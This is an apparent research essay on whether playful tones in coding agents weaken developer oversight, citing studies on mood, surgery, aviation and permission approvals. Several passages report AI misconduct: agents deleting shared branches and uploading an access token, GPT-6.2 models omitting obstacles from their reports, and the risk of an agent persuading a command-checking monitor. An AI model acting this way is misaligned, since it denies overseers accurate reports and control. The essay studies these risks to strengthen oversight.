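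Most of the studies in the review come from Forgas's laboratory, so independent replications are important. Marc-André Reinhard and Norbert Schwarz provided some support in *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*, where people detected lies more accurately in a sad mood than in a happy one. They had predicted that sad people would attend more to what a speaker says, and happy people more to nonverbal cues. This idea can be applied to an agent's report, where the test results are the content and the cheerful tone is an irrelevant cue.

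Another of Forgas's findings has replicated less well. In 1998 he reported that happy people were more prone to a common error in explaining other people's behaviour. Stalder and Cook found the same effect only among people who were already having a good day. They also suspected that Forgas's method might have contained hints about the expected answers.

Lie detection is an imperfect model for code review. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, untrained people judge only about 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. This corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.2, a sensitivity so low that a good mood could reduce it very little. Developers also have far better evidence than a stranger's face, because they can read the code and run it.

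Making developers more suspicious would not necessarily help either. In an experiment in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, people made to feel distrustful rated truth tellers as more deceptive than liars, while people made to feel trusting judged more accurately. A gloomy agent might therefore raise more objections without raising better ones.

The studies of programmers and the studies of scepticism may both be right, because they measured different abilities. Someone answering a debugging question or solving a puzzle already knows there is a problem, while someone reviewing an agent's change has to decide whether there is one. A lively mood could help a developer find the cause of a known crash, perhaps by making them persist longer, and still make them slower to suspect a change that looks fine.

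### Irrelevant talk in surgery and aviation

Even if a joke has no effect on mood, it takes up some attention. Surgery is one of the few settings where irrelevant talk can be compared with an objective outcome. *Impact of case-relevant and case-irrelevant communication within the surgical team* (Tschan, Seelandt and colleagues, 2015) reports on 167 abdominal operations at a Swiss hospital. Observers recorded every exchange and classified it as relevant to the case or irrelevant, with joking, laughing and conversation about other topics all counted as irrelevant. Infection specialists later checked whether the patients' wounds had become infected.

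Irrelevant talk during the last 20 minutes of an operation, when the team closes the wound, was associated with more infections of the incision. The odds of infection were 1.29 times as high for each additional exchange, after adjustment for other risks. Teams averaged 6.9 irrelevant exchanges in this phase when the patient developed such an infection, and 2.9 when the patient had no infection. Irrelevant talk earlier in the operation had no clear link with infection. More talk about the operation itself was associated with fewer infections deeper in the body.

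Tschan and colleagues suggest that a junior surgeon often closes the wound just as everyone else begins to relax, and that conversation makes the stitching less careful. However, only ten patients had incision infections, so a few cases could have changed the result considerably. The researchers also did not assign teams to talk or keep quiet, and a tired team might both chat more and stitch worse. Other distractions, such as noise and opening doors, showed no link with infection, which is surprising if distraction was the cause. The researchers suggest this is because people find meaningful speech harder to ignore than noise.

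The study also did not separate jokes from other irrelevant talk. A follow-up by members of the same group, *More Than Talking About the Weekend* (Widmer, Keller and colleagues, 2018), analysed what surgical teams talked about in 125 operations. Most irrelevant exchanges concerned other work, such as the next patient. Small talk was most common near the end, after the senior surgeon had left, and less common in operations the surgeons found difficult. The researchers concluded that teams adapt their conversation to the task, and advised hospitals to support this rather than forbid irrelevant talk.

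A coding agent with a fixed persona may not adapt in this way, because it cannot detect whether the developer is concentrating and may not identify which of its changes are dangerous.

Aviation restricts distracting conversation more strictly. In 1974, an Eastern Air Lines plane crashed in fog near Charlotte, North Carolina, killing more than 70 people. The pilots had been chatting about politics and used cars during the approach, and investigators blamed poor cockpit discipline for their failure to keep track of their altitude. In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the "sterile cockpit rule", which forbids non-essential activities, including conversation, during taxiing, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruising.

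The sterile cockpit rule, which restricts nonessential conversation among pilots below 10,000 feet, was a response to accidents, and no experiment established that altitude as the right limit. Its principle could still be useful for coding agents. An agent could joke while a long test runs and report plainly when the developer has to make a decision, such as whether to merge a change or answer an approval prompt. Developers would get some of the fun without having to search for a warning among the jokes.

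### Entertaining details in instruction

Research on learning comes closer to the situation of a developer reading a report. Educational psychologists call interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson "seductive details". In a series of experiments, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer (1998) gave students a text explaining how lightning forms. Some versions included vivid facts about people and things that lightning had struck. Students who read these versions remembered fewer of the main ideas and were worse at applying them to new problems.

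Harp and Mayer concluded that the seductive details had led students to organise the text around the wrong topic. The harm was smaller when the details came at the end. If the same applies to an agent's reports, a joke in the first line would be riskier than one after the test results. A 2020 meta-analysis by Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope found that seductive details reduced learning by about a third of a standard deviation on average.

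Humour that illustrates the main point may work differently. Robert Kaplan and Gregory Pascoe (1977) showed students either a serious lecture or one with humorous examples. The jokes did not improve comprehension immediately afterwards, but six weeks later students remembered the material better if the jokes had illustrated it. An agent that reports "the calendar now accepts 31 February, a date with little to recommend it" tells the developer exactly where the fault is and perhaps makes it more memorable, which a pun on the project's name would not do.

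These experiments measured what students learned from correct texts. None tested whether readers could find a mistake. The lessons were also much longer than a report of a few lines. The results suggest where to place a joke and what it should be about, but not how many faults a developer would miss.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies varied a coding assistant's tone and counted the errors developers missed, and such an experiment may not exist yet. The closest studies tested warm or humorous chatbots with factual claims rather than code. If the warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* did make people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, the effect was closer to making them more reluctant to object than to making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

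A test with code would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 350 judgements of faulty changes for each version of the agent. If each developer reviewed ten faulty changes, each version would need at least 36 developers, and probably more, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The developers would also have to review good changes so that the researchers could separate sensitivity from the threshold.

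Wolfe's results show that people who frequently find faults stay ready to object. If researchers made a quarter or half of the changes faulty to save time, a playful agent might appear harmless in the laboratory but still lead developers to miss the rare faults in everyday work.

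## Oversight of an agent while it works

Oversight is the user's ability to follow what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Someone reviewing finished code can compare it with the old version, take as long as necessary, and reject the change before anyone uses it. But an agent also runs commands, which can do harm before anyone reviews the code, and some of their effects never appear in the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

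### One session, step by step

In the invented session below, a developer asks a playful agent to move customers' addresses into a new database table. The last column lists possibilities, not findings.

| What happens | What the developer needs to notice | What a playful tone might do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes to copy the addresses, switch the website to the new table and delete the old column | The deletion is irreversible | A joke about spring cleaning makes the deletion sound routine |
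| It sends updates while reading the code | It has assumed that each customer has only one address | The developer reads the updates because they are fun, or misses the assumption among the jokes |
| It asks for permission to run a script | The command would change the live database, not the test copy | Banter draws attention away from the command |
| The tests run for ten minutes | Nothing yet | Jokes keep the developer at the screen |
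| It cannot find last night's backup and continues without it | A mistake would now be permanent | A joke about the backup makes its absence seem minor |
| The developer begins to suspect a mistake | There is still time to interrupt | Stopping a friendly agent feels rude, or asking it a basic question feels easier |
| The agent reports that it has finished | Three tests never ran | A joke takes the place of the number or the reason |

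The developer has something to judge at every point except the ten-minute wait. At those points, the same joke could help or harm, depending on whether the developer would have read the message without it.

### How often people approve, interrupt and leave the agent alone

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and has published detailed figures on how they supervise it. These figures don't cover tone, but they indicate how much attention people pay to the messages in which tone could matter.

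In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months before.

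Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down this change, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" and still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The comparison with beginners also has a weakness. People who dislike or distrust an agent may stop using it long before their 750th session, so the remaining users could be more trusting than beginners even if no one changed.

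Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than an error. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

The agent can also stop to ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude did this more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent's working style therefore partly determines how much say a developer has in a difficult task.

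#### Permission requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An experiment by the company suggests that many users are careless. The high approval rate alone does not prove this, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Once in each session, a permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

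The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers may do better in real work. The decline over a session could also partly reflect a change in who was still being tested, if people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The experiment measured only hits, so it cannot show whether testers failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to object. Still, another company has noticed something similar. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the maker of the code editor Cursor, Gomes and McPeak observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

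If developers catch only 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, a playful tone can't lower that rate much. It could do more harm where people still pay attention. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may do so because they prefer another design rather than because they spotted a danger, but they evidently read the plans. A joke that makes an irreversible step sound harmless might therefore matter more in a plan than in a permission request late in a session.

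Many Claude Code users now see fewer of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model checks commands and blocks those that look dangerous. More of what these users know about the agent's work therefore comes from its updates and final report.

### More output and less human review

Developers who miss something during a session may expect a colleague to catch it in review, but this has become less certain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team accepts.

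The company reached the target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
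| At least one automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from roughly 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer's silent approvals doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. A reviewer who approves silently may still have read the code closely and had nothing to add.

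The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which counts against the view that lighter review let through many more serious faults. But He and colleagues describe such measures as coarse. Developers revert a change only after someone finds a fault in it, and some faults stay hidden for a long time. The researchers also could not randomly assign developers to use AI, so the exact size of its effect on output remains uncertain.

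Evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

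At the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of changes now receive no human review. The developer who ran the agent may be the only person who looks at these changes, and may know them mostly from the agent's description.

### The agent's account of its own work

Under OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the agent should send an update every 30 seconds while it works, separate from its final answer. OpenAI describes these updates as a place to think out loud "in a calm, companionable way". Most should be one or two sentences long, and the agent should vary their structure. It must also announce every edit before making it.

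The agent's instructions require its updates and final answer to match the personality in tone. The agent must also tell the user if it could not do something, such as run the tests. When the user asks for a command's output, the agent must relay the important details, because the user cannot see the output. It must not praise its plan by comparing it with an obviously worse one. But no rule requires plain language for failures, so under the Friendly setting the model decides whether to joke about them.

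In its newer advice for GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends telling the model to write a final answer that makes sense to someone who has not read its updates, because the interface collapses the updates when the final answer appears. A warning that the agent gave only in an update may therefore be hidden when the developer decides whether to merge. OpenAI also warns that the model can carry shorthand from its work into the final answer. A running joke could cause the same problem. For example, if the agent has been calling the payment module "the dragon" while it works, a developer who reads only the final answer will not know what has failed when it says "the dragon is still asleep".

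### Leaving out an obstacle

An agent's account of its work can also be incomplete, whatever its tone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses in a section called "Blocker Deception".

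Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not know which model it was compared with. He advises developers to run the tests themselves and read the changed code before merging.

Nothing in these results suggests that playfulness caused the omissions. The problem increased in GPT-6.2 Astra even though it writes more concisely and directly by default than earlier models. Its brevity may have contributed, but OpenAI has not reported that it did.

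Omission is a separate problem from tone, since a solemn report can leave out the missing backup and a joking one can mention it. A developer who reads a joke about a failed test at least knows the test failed and can ask about it, but a developer whose report omits the failure has no reason to ask. To detect an omission, the developer has to compare the report with an independent record, such as the list of commands the agent ran. Changing the personality to None would not supply the missing fact, and instructing the agent to report every obstacle would not stop it from joking about them.

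A playful persona could still increase omissions as well as change the tone of an agent's reports if it made the agent neglect the rule about reporting obstacles, much as roles made models neglect formal requirements in Ji and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test this by giving an agent tasks with a known obstacle, with and without the persona, and counting how often it mentions the obstacle.

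### Joking about bad news

When the agent reports a failure, a joke might change how seriously the developer takes it. Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer studied a similar situation among people in *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (2019). In their experiments, people revealed something negative about themselves either seriously or with humour, as a job applicant might when asked about weaknesses. Observers thought better of those who used humour, but also judged the negative information to be less true and less important.

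This effect helps a job applicant, but if it carries over to coding agents, it would harm a developer who needs to know what went wrong. The developer might take the playful report on the login fix less seriously than the plain one, even though both contain the same facts and advice.

This is an inference, since the experiments involved neither agents nor code. The "less true" effect seems unlikely to carry over when a report gives an exact count of failed tests, because the developer can run them again. The "less important" effect is more plausible. The developer can't tell from a test count whether two failures are a nuisance or a reason to cancel the release, so the tone of the message could influence that judgement. The developer also has a stake in the software, whereas someone who evaluates a stranger's weakness may not care much whether it is real.

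Jokes about one's own failures can also backfire. Bitterly and Alison Wood Brooks later warned in *Harvard Business Review* that self-deprecating humour is risky for people of lower status when it concerns a skill essential to their job. Programming is essential to a coding agent's job, so a developer might trust the agent less if it jokes about its broken code. The developer would then oversee it more strictly, but wouldn't necessarily look for the right fault.

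### Updates that people enjoy

Supporters of playful agents can answer that a warning is useless if nobody reads it. With an update every 30 seconds, plain messages may become as easy to ignore as permission requests. If jokes keep developers reading, they might notice a wrong assumption after three minutes instead of forty, which would outweigh a slight loss of seriousness. The LessWrong post on whimsy makes a similar claim about developers who dread each new message.

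*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the idea that enjoyment matters. The researchers analysed 134 social media posts, with more than 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 people about "vibe coding", which means building software by conversing with an AI and specifying little in advance. They found that joy and flow (complete absorption in an activity) were important reasons for working this way, though they had not set out to study either. Flow depends partly on continuous feedback about progress, which frequent updates can provide.

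A person can be absorbed in working with an agent without watching it closely. People in flow lose track of time and feel that the work takes little effort, but oversight sometimes requires them to stop and do something tedious, such as reading a command word by word. Pimenova and colleagues describe checking in vibe coding as improvised, and list reliability and debugging among the recurring complaints. Their data came largely from online communities of people interested in vibe coding, and they did not compare playful agents with plain ones.

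Experiments with chatbots offer only limited support for the argument. Degachi and colleagues' joking chatbot drew more page visits, and Sigma's puns kept people teaching for longer, but neither clearly improved people's results. Jokes may hold attention, but nobody has shown that people attend to the part of the message that matters. Eye tracking could settle this for coding agents by recording whether developers who read a playful update also look at the assumption or file name in it.

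The high rejection rate for plans suggests an alternative to jokes for getting developers to read an agent's updates. Plans come less often than permission requests and give developers a real choice. Developers might be more likely to read updates if the agent sent fewer of them and each one gave them something to decide.

### Arrangements that limit where play appears

The most obvious compromise is to require plain language for failures, skipped checks and risky actions, and to allow jokes elsewhere. It resembles the aviation rule against idle conversation at critical moments. A developer could put it in an instruction file:

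> Report failed tests, missing files, assumptions and irreversible actions in plain words. Do not joke in those sentences or in requests for permission. Elsewhere, joke as much as you like.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect and comes mainly from research on humorous disclosures. The developer gives up little, because most of the jokes remain. The main doubt is whether the agent would comply. Sanglard noticed that his agent followed its instruction file less closely as a session grew long, which is also when people are least attentive to permission requests. The agent must also recognise that an action is risky, and in some incidents in Anthropic's log, agents evidently did not.

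A more dependable option is to keep the agent's wording out of permission requests and have the harness display only the exact command and a fixed description of its possible effects. Anthropic applies this principle to the model that checks commands in auto mode, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's prose. This is meant to prevent the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the checker did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing has less influence when the record is shorter. The test added two kinds of text at once and involved a model rather than a person, so it is only suggestive evidence of how an agent's prose affects developers.

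Of these arrangements, automatic checks have the best evidence, although they address inattention rather than tone. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automatic checks would also leave people with fewer routine requests, so a larger share of the remaining ones should be refused. Wolfe's search experiments suggest that this would help people stay ready to object.

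A developer can require final reports to include a fixed set of items, such as which tests ran, which failed, which did not run and what blocked the work. OpenAI reduced omissions by adding instructions, though this does not show that developers then notice more. A fixed list would also make it harder for a joke to replace a fact, because developers could see when an item was empty or vague.

Playfulness can also appear in the interface instead of the agent's messages. The whimsical words Claude Code displays while it works and Codex's animated pets cannot change what the agent reports, and they appear while the agent is busy, when the developer often has nothing to decide. No one seems to have measured whether developers find them distracting or companionable.

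A Codex user can type /personality and choose Pragmatic or None before a risky step. But the user has to foresee the risk, and switching may also change how the agent works just when the user most needs it to be predictable.
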